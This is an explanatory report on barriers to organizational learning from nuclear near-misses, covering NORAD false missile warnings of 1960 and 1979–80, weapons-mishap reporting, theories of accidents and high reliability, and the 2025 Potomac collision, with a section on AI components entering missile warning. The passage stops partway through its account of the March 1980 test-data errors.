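# Barriers to organizational learning from nuclear safety near-misses, and what they imply for AI in nuclear warning

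## What is a nuclear near-miss, and how would an organization learn from one?

Since 1960 the United States has run a network of long-range radars, and later satellites, to detect a missile attack on North America. Many times, it has indicated attacks that were not happening. One of the earliest false alarms came on 5 October 1960, five days after the first radar, at Thule in Greenland, began operating. The radar picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the computers raised the highest alarm level at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warnings of air and missile attack. According to *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history by the Air Force's Air Defense Command, the staff treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no points of impact. Engineers then changed the system so that echoes from the moon no longer reached the computers.

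*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives a more alarming version of the story, in which the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, supports the calmer account that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, discounted the alarm. The official histories are probably the better guide to what the staff did, although the command that later ran the radar wrote one of them.

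The moonrise alarm was a near-miss, meaning an event that could have led to serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard, a person's judgement or chance. It was also a false warning, an indication of attack when there is none. Every false warning from a machine begins with an anomaly, which is any output or behaviour of a system that departs from what it should produce, whether or not anyone notices. Most anomalies never come near to causing harm. The root cause of an event is the underlying design, procedure, incentive or policy without which it would not have occurred or could not recur. People can disagree about what the root cause is. The immediate cause of the 1960 alarm was the moon, but a plausible root cause is that the Air Force put the radar into service before anyone had worked out which harmless objects might look like missiles on it.

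### From the sensor to the president

A warning chain is the sequence of sensors, computers, analysts and conferences that turns raw signals into a judgement about whether an attack is under way. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. One of the fullest public descriptions of the American chain is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a run of false alerts. The equipment has changed since then, but the report sets out the logic of the chain clearly.

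Satellites first detect the infrared signature of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and computers compare it with signatures from earlier Soviet missiles. Ground radars then track the object itself. Engineers call this use of two sensing methods dual phenomenology. Because the methods rely on different physical effects, something that causes an error in one will usually not cause an error in the other.

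An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact. Wainstein and colleagues estimated that satellites would give perhaps 27 minutes of warning and the northern radars close to 15. A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves much less time, and the coastal radars of that period gave three to seven minutes. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the US national security adviser, to report a submarine missile off Oregon. The radar had actually picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom wondered afterwards "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

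The next step is processing. In 1980 the satellites and the main submarine-warning radar sent data to four command posts at once: NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and passed the results to the other three posts. Officers there could therefore compare some of NORAD's results with data straight from the sensors. Meanwhile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites to find out whether the launch was a valid threat.

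If the data are ambiguous or threatening, the command posts confer. These conferences have three grades, and Hart and Goldwater counted far fewer at each successive grade.

| Conference | Who takes part | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | To judge whether the data indicate a threat to North America | 3,703 routine, plus 147 on possible threats |
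| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | To determine the nature of the threat and begin protecting the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | To respond to a threat that persists | 0 |

The falling rocket body led to one of the four threat assessment conferences. Test data in NORAD's computers led to another in November 1979, and a faulty chip led to a third in June 1980. The other, in March 1980, concerned real missiles that Soviet submarines had fired in a training launch. The projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo in the National Security Archive's collection, that conference lasted five minutes, by which time officers had determined that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

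The president joins only at the last stage. Up to October 1980 no real warning had reached that stage, although President Carter joined a simulated missile attack conference in October 1977, according to the National Security Archive (2024). A president would have had little information to act on. Wainstein and colleagues reported that exercises with the radars of the 1960s left leaders knowing roughly how many warheads were coming, roughly where and when they would land, and perhaps which country had sent them. With that information, leaders had to decide whether to strike back, and whether to hit nuclear forces alone, other military targets as well, or cities too. The whole process is short even when the warning is false. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden examined four well-known false warnings from 1979 to 1995 and judged that each probably lasted less than ten minutes.

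### Weapons mishaps and the reporting categories

One kind of near-miss is a false warning. The other is a mishap with a country's own weapons, or with the aircraft, missiles and vehicles that carry them. Such mishaps include crashes, fires, lost bombs and warheads that crews move unknowingly. A false warning is dangerous because leaders might act on it, while a mishap can spread plutonium or set off explosives without anyone making a decision.

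The US military sorts mishaps by code names, or "flagwords". The current Air Force definitions are in the Department of the Air Force's *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024), a mandatory manual. From most to least severe, the main ones are:

- NUCFLASH: an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained event that could create a risk of war, such as the unauthorized launch of a nuclear-capable missile.
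- Broken Arrow: an accident that could not create a risk of war but involves, for example, a fire or conventional explosion in a nuclear weapon, radioactive contamination, or a crew jettisoning a bomb.
- Empty Quiver: the loss, theft or seizure of a weapon.
- Bent Spear: a lesser incident, such as damage to a weapon that calls for major rework, or an event that could lead to an accident.
- Dull Sword: a safety deficiency below the level of an accident or incident, such as a malfunction that might leave a safety device armed, or uncertified software on a weapon system that requires certification.

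Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows* (2008) gives examples of both types of incident. The 1966 mid-air collision over Palomares, Spain, which scattered four bombs and released radioactive material, was a Broken Arrow. A Bent Spear occurred in 2007, when an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot, North Dakota, to Barksdale, Louisiana.

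The responsible unit must send a first message within 24 hours for a Bent Spear or anything worse, and within five days of notification for a Dull Sword. The Air Force Safety Center compiles Dull Sword deficiencies and their trends into a quarterly summary. Staff normally don't have to report a recognizable fault if their technical instructions already include a remedy. This saves a good deal of paperwork, but it also means that a familiar fault can recur many times without appearing in the safety record.

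The manual's flagword criteria don't include a false warning of an incoming attack. The nearest is the Dull Sword criterion for a command-and-control fault that falsely indicates the launch, release or arming of a weapon. Operational reports go through a separate channel, where NUCFLASH is defined more broadly and includes threatening detections by a missile warning system. There is therefore a category for a false warning serious enough to suggest a risk of war, but no obvious equivalent of Dull Sword for a minor anomaly in the warning computers, at least in the Air Force's weapons safety rules.

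### Five steps of learning

To learn from a near-miss, an organization has to notice it, report it, investigate it, correct what went wrong, and remember both the correction and the reason for it. These steps have to happen in order, and a failure at an early one usually makes the later ones impossible.

The first step fails when nobody notices the anomaly. The missiles from Minot sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before anyone realised they carried nuclear warheads. An anomaly is easy to notice when an alarm sounds, but much harder when a system produces a plausible wrong answer.

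Reporting fails when the person who notices a fault clears it and carries on, or tells someone who doesn't record it. Senators Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody kept records of false data sent out by computers or communications devices in the warning system. NORAD's spokesmen thought this might happen two or three times a year. Without records, neither they nor the senators could check that figure or see whether the same component was failing each time. Silent absorption occurs when staff filter out an anomaly, work around it or never notice it, so that no record, investigation or correction follows.

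An investigation can fail by stopping too soon, often once it has faulted the person closest to the event. The Air Force's first inquiry into the Minot flight reaffirmed the existing security procedures and found that airmen had become complacent. That may well be true, but complacency across several crews has its own causes, and an inquiry that stops before identifying them gives commanders little to change except the airmen.

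Correction fails when nobody funds a recommendation or takes responsibility for it, or when the fix covers only the part that broke. Memory is the least visible step. Officers rotate to new posts, files stay classified, and years later an engineer may remove a safeguard because nobody can explain what it was for. The quarterly summary of Dull Swords is one modest defence against this loss of knowledge.

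By this measure, NORAD and the Air Force did well with the moonrise false alarm. The staff noticed it at once, engineers traced the echoes and blocked them, and two official histories recorded it. It is harder to judge whether the correction went beyond that technical fix.

### Local fixes and root causes

A local fix prevents the same failure from recurring but leaves its root cause in place. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied learning in organizations, made a similar distinction in the 1970s between single-loop and double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people detect an error and correct their actions without changing their goals or assumptions. In double-loop learning, they also question those goals and assumptions. The usual illustration of a single loop is a thermostat, which switches the heating on whenever a room falls below the set temperature. A person who asks whether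 that temperature is the right one has begun a second loop.

The early history of the Thule radar is an example of the single loop. After the moon incident, electrical interference caused spurious reports, which investigators traced to vehicles near the radar reflectors and to maintenance signal generators. Crews fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and confined the generators to screened rooms. Then satellites and their fragments began to trigger alarms at Thule and at the second radar site in Alaska, until engineers installed another modification in July 1961. The ADC history describes the false-alarm problem as resolved by the start of 1962. All three fixes seem to have worked, and each dealt with a single source of error after it had caused trouble.

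Forden sees the same pattern in the later cases, where officials solved the specific problem and the next false warning came from a different source. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, credited NORAD with correcting the faults behind its recent false warnings but found that it was still required to use computers that could not meet its needs.

Local fixes are still useful. They are quick, and a known fault in a warning system needs a remedy right away. Some also protect against more than the error that prompted them. After sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite to give a false alarm in 1983, the Soviet Union apparently launched further satellites to view the American missile fields from a second angle. The second view also protects against any other error that affects a single line of sight.

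Not every root cause has a technical fix. Hart and Goldwater described how satellite operators must keep the system sensitive enough to catch every launch, but not so sensitive that harmless detections overwhelm it. No setting eliminates both missed launches and harmless detections, but leaders can decide how much confirmation to require before forces react, and how much of the available time to spend getting it. These are double-loop questions, and they are harder for an engineer or a duty officer to raise because people much higher up decide the answers.

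### Where AI is entering nuclear warning

Missile warning has used computers from the beginning, but AI components are new. An AI component is a machine-learned part of a system, such as a signal classifier, a data-fusion model or a language model that summarizes reports. As of late 2026, there is better public evidence of AI in the intelligence surrounding the warning chain than in the chain itself.

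Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the existing US early-warning systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the results. The clearest confirmed use of AI is in conventional war, where the US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that AI is already used for intelligence analysis and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, where it could affect how leaders interpret a warning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on contracts and commanders' statements to argue that AI increasingly helps to predict launches. Both claims are plausible, but contracts and general statements are weaker evidence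 than a named system in service.

Other work is still being developed or has only been proposed. Agahi notes that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also discusses proposals to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of past launches, and to detect faulty sensors from unusual readings. Senior officers want AI in the command-and-control system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026).

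The most detailed plan is a request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Peck (2026) reported on it in September in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) calls for software that combines radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats within five seconds of the data arriving. DIU wants confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from, all of which would help an investigator after an error. It also wants outputs that can drive both automated command-and-control workflows and displays for human operators.

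An AI component of this sort would run before any duty officer called a conference. If it wrongly flagged a threat, people could notice the alert and question it. But if software meant to remove false tracks removed a real one, or rejected harmless objects for the wrong reasons, there might be no alarm or conference, and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

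## Do organizations learn from near-misses or take comfort from them?

An organization that notices a near-miss still has to decide what it means. When duty officers discount a false alarm, their commanders learn both that the system can produce false alarms and that people can catch them. The best-known study of which lesson nuclear forces have taken is Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Sagan, a political scientist, began the research believing that a serious nuclear accident in the United States was a remote possibility and that organizations learned by trial and error. He revised both beliefs after working through formerly classified archives.

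### Two theories of dangerous organizations

Sagan tested two competing theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the first, normal accident theory, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents come from the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in. In systems with both properties, small faults will sometimes combine into a large accident whatever the managers do. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. His examples included nuclear weapons and military early warning, and *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) applies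 the same reasoning to the systems that control nuclear alerts and launches.

High reliability theory grew out of fieldwork by researchers at Berkeley. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on observations of air traffic control at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity grid that included a nuclear plant. All three ran hazardous technology with far fewer failures than organization theory would predict. The researchers credited features such as technical expertise, a high priority on safety and close attention to small problems. In Sagan's summary, they believed that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

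Sagan drew opposing predictions from the two theories:

| Question | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Can good management prevent serious accidents? | Yes | Not in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled |
| Do backups make a system safer? | Yes, because one part can cover for another | Often not, because backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
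| How highly do leaders rank safety? | First | As one goal among several |
| Do organizations learn by trial and error? | Yes, and simulation adds to what experience teaches | Poorly, because people deny responsibility, report badly and rewrite history |

### Why Sagan turned to near-misses

Nuclear weapons ought to be an easy case for high reliability theory. No nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, American leaders gave very high priority to preventing accidental war, and military organizations can train and discipline their members more intensely than most employers. If Perrow's mechanisms appeared even there, they would probably appear in less favourable settings.

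A few decades without a catastrophe could not decide between the two theories, however, because Perrow expects catastrophes to be rare. Sagan therefore examined the near-misses to see whether backups had caused trouble, whether other goals had taken priority over safety, and whether commanders had fixed what went wrong. Purcell's (2004) review of *The Limits of Safety* lists the main cases as the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's warning system and the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule. Sagan used later events, such as the worldwide alert of American forces in 1973, to check whether the military had learned from the earlier ones.

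One of his cases is from the missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so pilots there heard the signal to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway flashing his lights. The case fits Perrow's view of safeguards rather well, because an alarm meant to protect the bases created the danger.

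Sagan identified four constraints on learning from such events. Feedback is ambiguous, since people can read the same event as a warning or as a success. Accidents and near-accidents also set off a search for someone to blame, and Marsden's *Barriers to learning from experience* quotes Sagan's observation that the "politics of blame" make learning very difficult. The people who know most about an error have reasons to report it badly or not at all. Secrecy stops units from sharing what they have learned. In a conference abstract, also called *Limits of safety*, Sagan traced the problem to members' interest in their own unit's budget, mission, autonomy and reputation, as distinct from the safety of the whole organization.

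Sagan did not think the nuclear commands were incompetent. In the book's conclusion, which Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that political leaders had asked for the impossible by wanting forces that could always attack at a moment's notice and would never have a serious accident. He thought the commands had done worse than the public knew, but better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

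### The 1994 exchange

In December 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a debate about the book. In his contribution, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, Todd La Porte objected that his group had never held the optimistic theory Sagan attributed to it. They had described how a few organizations ran hazardous operations unusually well, but had not claimed that the same features would guarantee safety elsewhere.

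La Porte had a point, especially about learning. Researchers from the high reliability school write in *Organizing for Reliability* that they first became interested in groups in which "the first error was the last trial". Such groups cannot rely on trial and error, and the researchers wanted to understand how they managed without it. But the school also listed learning from accidents and near-misses among the conditions for reliability, so Sagan was entitled to ask whether nuclear commands had met that condition.

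Perrow was much happier with the book, and wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". He thought Sagan's main addition was the role of group interests. Perrow's theory had mostly concerned what operators and designers can understand, whereas Sagan had found people who understood a danger but had reasons not to act on it. Perrow also suggested why some industries avoid errors better than others. In aviation, for example, influential people fly, and many outside bodies receive information about failures.

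Sagan developed this idea in *Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability*, arguing that both schools had paid too little attention to conflicts of interest within and between organizations. On this view, whether a near-miss leads to a correction depends partly on who would gain from the correction, who would lose, and which of them has more power.

### Which of these claims can be tested?

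Perrow's broadest claim is close to untestable. He says that an accident will happen in a certain kind of system but not by when, so no run of safe years can count against the claim. A narrower version, that complex and tightly coupled industries should have more accidents than others, can be tested, and it fits the evidence poorly. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that airliners and nuclear weapons have very good safety records, while mining, which ranks fairly low on Perrow's scale, has historically been very dangerous. They also quote Perrow's admission that he may have judged how complex and coupled some systems were partly from how often they failed, which would make the argument circular.

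High reliability theory has a similar weakness. The Berkeley researchers looked for features shared by organizations with good records, but had no matching group of organizations that had failed. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) describes the work as an ethnographic endeavour. Ethnography is a good way to find out how people keep a dangerous operation running, but it can't show that organizations that fail lack the same habits.

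The claims about learning are easier to test. After a near-miss, a historian can check which of the five steps of learning the organization completed and whether the same root cause produced another event. A recurrence is evidence against learning, while a correction that lasts for decades under similar conditions is evidence for it. Sagan's archival work is most convincing on these questions, but he chose dramatic cases, and a fault that an engineer quietly fixes before it causes an alarm leaves much less in the archives. His evidence shows that learning failed in important cases, but not how often it fails.

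### Reading one event in two ways

Leveson and colleagues remark that readers can take Sagan's collection of near-misses as proof of luck or as proof of strong defences. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz described this ambiguity more generally in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), a paper on how organizations learn from rare events. They wrote that each time a pilot avoids a collision, the event provides "evidence both for the threat and for its irrelevance".

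*Hazardous states and accidents*, an essay on reliability, explains that an accident happens only when a system is in a hazardous state and also meets unfavourable conditions. The accident rate is therefore the frequency of hazardous states multiplied by the chance that one causes harm. A near-miss is evidence about both. The bear incident should have raised estimates of the frequency, because it showed that the alarms could misfire, and slightly lowered estimates of the chance of harm, because somebody caught the error.

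An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose officials think an alarm is equally likely to misfire once a year or once in ten years, and that their last safeguard is equally likely to stop 99 percent or 80 percent of misfires. They should then expect an accident about once in 17 years. During the next year, one misfire occurs and the safeguard stops it. Officials should now think the higher misfire rate is about four times as likely as the lower one, but their confidence in the better safeguard should rise only from 50 to 55 percent. The near-miss should worry them, because they should now expect an accident about once in 13 years.

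If they had already known the misfire rate, however, they would learn only that the safeguard had worked once more, and their estimate of the risk should fall by about a tenth. Comfort is therefore reasonable when a tested safeguard stops a hazard people already knew about, and much less so after a surprise. A near-miss is also less reassuring if the safeguard was not part of the design. Nobody had planned for an officer to drive onto the runway at Volk Field, so commanders could not count on one doing so again.

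Organizations also have very few serious events to learn from. Hart and Goldwater, for example, counted only four threat assessment conferences. A process with only an even chance of handling each one correctly would still handle all four correctly one time in sixteen. March, Sproull and Tamuz suggested that organizations can learn more from so few cases by studying a single event in great detail and from several points of view, and by treating near-misses and simulations as additional cases. They warned, though, that a group may agree on a false lesson. If commanders share a confident story about why an alarm did no harm, the organization will remember that story whether or not it is correct.

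### Experiments on near-misses

Psychological experiments suggest that people tend to take comfort from near-misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a space mission whose decisions led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the manager of the near-miss about as highly as the manager of the success, and both well above the manager of the failure, although only luck separated the near-miss from the failure.

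In a second set of experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when bad weather threatened. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on the chance of failure, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group was more likely to take the risk. Its members seemed to feel safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. Dillon and Tinsley also considered whether they were sensibly revising the odds, as in the case of the familiar hazard above, and found that this explanation did not fit well.

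How people respond to a near-miss depends on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricanes and deepwater drilling. People who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. A false warning that officers dismiss within minutes is easy to see as a disaster that did not occur.

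These experiments tested individuals, mostly on imaginary decisions, but organizations have records, specialists and rules that individuals lack. The results for organizations are more mixed. They don't support the word "unequivocal", which AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, applies to the research on how people perceive near-misses. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined US airlines from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. So organizations can learn from near-misses, but they tend not to learn from the ones that look harmless.

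### How a deviation becomes normal

When a near-miss keeps recurring without apparent harm, people may stop seeing it as a departure from the standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers reviewed the damage and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return became part of the evidence for accepting somewhat worse damage. Leveson and colleagues add that the seals came in pairs, and that managers relied too heavily on the second seal to hold if the first failed.

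In Vaughan's account, the engineers mostly followed the rules and worked in the open. Better reporting alone would not have solved the problem, because the reports already existed and the organization had agreed on a reassuring interpretation of them.

### The 2025 collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following a river route that ran beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the river's eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path. The NTSB's official investigation report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), found a great deal of earlier evidence of the danger.

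| Evidence near the airport | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Of these, less than 600 feet apart horizontally | Same | 210 |
| Of these, less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | Same | 85 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
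| Controllers' mandatory reports of such close calls | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| Automated alerts of possible risk, of all kinds | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 |

The two figures of 85 come from different sources, one from radar and the other from pilots. The radar counts cover 944,179 commercial flights and include many encounters in which a pilot had the other aircraft in sight and was properly keeping clear of it. The figure of 15,214 is therefore not a count of near-disasters, but it does show how often safety depended on one pilot seeing another aircraft, sometimes at night against the lights of the city.

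None of those encounters ended in a collision, but this is weaker evidence that the arrangement worked than it might seem. If each encounter had carried a one in 5,000 chance of a collision, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of no collisions. At 390 encounters a month, that risk would mean a collision roughly every 13 months. Earlier years without a collision suggest that the true risk was lower, although traffic at the airport was increasing.

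Some of the data were misleading. Airliners carry a system that orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Near Reagan National, it issued 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But to avoid nuisance alerts, the system does not issue them below 900 feet during descent, so it could not give one where the helicopter route crossed the approach. An analyst who relied on this rate would have had little reason to worry about the route.

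People noticed the danger and many reported it, but investigation was weak. FAA reviewers examined the 874 automated alerts mainly for rule violations and classified none as a near midair collision. Before the accident, nobody at the FAA routinely combined the radar data to see where aircraft were coming close together. The Army's voluntary near-miss system had no reports from the area, even though about half the helicopter flights through that section of the route in the previous year had exceeded the height limit at some point.

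Attempts to fix the problem failed too. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers and helicopter operators formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of the route. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that senior managers gave little explanation of why nothing came of it. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger points as "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because its chart standards used that word for hazards on the ground. CNN quoted the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying, "For years, no one listened" (Skores and Muntean, 2026).

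The NTSB described how it gradually became normal for controllers to rely mainly on pilots' eyesight to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Controllers spoke of "making it work" when traffic was heavy, and their success at this kept the arrangement going.

The case is awkward for high reliability theory, which La Porte and Consolini had based partly on FAA air traffic control. It doesn't refute the theory, since American airlines had gone more than 20 years without an accident this deadly. Leveson and colleagues had argued that air traffic control was safe because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with ample distance between aircraft and separate airspace for different kinds of flight. On this stretch of river, the FAA had given up much of that separation. It removed the stretch from its helicopter charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision and almost twelve years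 after the near-miss that first led the working group to ask for a change.

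## What did NORAD learn from its false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980?

Between October 1979 and June 1980, the American warning system produced a series of unusual alerts that reached the White House or senior Pentagon officials. Congress had them investigated twice, and the government has since declassified many of the officials' memos from the time. Historians can therefore compare the officials' public statements with their internal ones.

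The table draws on the Senate report by Hart and Goldwater, on Pentagon and White House memos, and on the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

| Date | What appeared | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | One submarine missile off Oregon | Officially, a falling rocket body | Threat assessment conference |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Test data in the live computers | Threat assessment conference; interceptors and an airborne command post took off |
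| 5 and 6 March 1980 | Simulated data reported as real | A computer error, then a wrongly set switch | Missile display conferences |
| 14 March 1980 | A missile that might reach North America | A real Soviet training launch | Threat assessment conference; an airborne command post began to taxi |
| 28 May 1980 | Little public detail | Apparently a forerunner of the June fault | No known movement of forces |
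| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | A faulty chip | Threat assessment conference; bomber crews started engines; an airborne command post took off |
| 6 June 1980 | Much the same | The same chip | Bomber crews started engines |

The October alert came from an ageing radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon. Odom (1979) described it in a memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, to his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. The radar indicated "with high confidence" that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing Brzezinski and the defense secretary, Harold Brown, into a higher-level call, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a falling space object with the same high confidence.

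Two days later, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that nobody knew what the radar had detected. Investigators had suspected a decaying Soviet object, but further work made that look less likely, and the radar's software was supposed to recognize such objects. A year later, Hart and Goldwater gave a decaying rocket body as the cause without expressing doubt. Later analysis may have settled the question, or the most likely explanation may have become the official one because nobody found a better one.

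### A simulated attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD was testing software for its new 427M warning computers, and a simulated attack from the tests had appeared on the live displays. The computers automatically sent the same warning to SAC, the Pentagon, and command centres in Canada and Britain.

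The simulation looked like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015). Officers could not reject it from the pattern alone, so they had to compare it with the sensor data.

In a top secret memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Brown explained how officers recognized the false alarm. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally but had reported no launches. The radars had detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment.

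Meanwhile, ten interceptors took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, also took off, without Carter or Brown on board. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces reacted too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. He had reasons to give a calm account, but a secret memo to the president is probably better evidence on this point than a summary written decades later.

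### The story of the wrong tape

Officials told reporters that the 1979 alert had not been urgent enough to notify top government or military leaders, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). Press reports based on Pentagon briefings said that a NORAD staff member had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer. This explanation was easy to understand, and it blamed the alert on one person's carelessness.

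The internal record doesn't support the story that an operator's mistake caused the 1979 false warning. The National Security Archive calls that story a distortion, because the simulation was part of the software tests and moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable to the US mission at NATO, was closer to the record. It described a test tape that NORAD had inadvertently transmitted and did not mention an operator's mistake.

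NORAD's own investigation took four months. Its review board worked much like an aircraft accident board and ran its last test on 14 February 1980. In March, NORAD's commander wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not reproduce the exact failure of the machine involved, a message generator and recorder (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

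When investigators cannot reproduce a failure, they can block every route they can think of, but they can't show that those routes include the one the data took. Yet in November Brown had told Carter that NORAD had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding staff to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Months later, the board found that it could not identify the cause.

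The White House was not satisfied. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Carter wrote on Brown's memo that the event was "a serious mistake" that Brown should have reported to him immediately. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and wanted Brown to state plainly what had happened.

When Senator Hart visited NORAD that December, he asked why anyone had allowed development tests on the warning computers. His briefers answered that NORAD had recommended a separate computer for testing, but the request had been denied for "lack of funds", according to the National Security Archive. The lack of a separate computer is a better candidate for the root cause than the tape because, whatever moved the simulation, it could not have reached the live screens from a computer with no connection to them.

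### Test data again, in March 1980

Two errors soon tested the new precautions. On 5 March, during a test of a new radar on the West Coast, a computer treated a simulated target as real. The next day, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly, and test data went out as real data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two memos dated 7 March with different accounts of who was at fault for the second error. A draft by the Joint Staff blames the operator in Australia, while William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote that staff at Buckley, the satellite station in the United States, had given Australia the wrong order.

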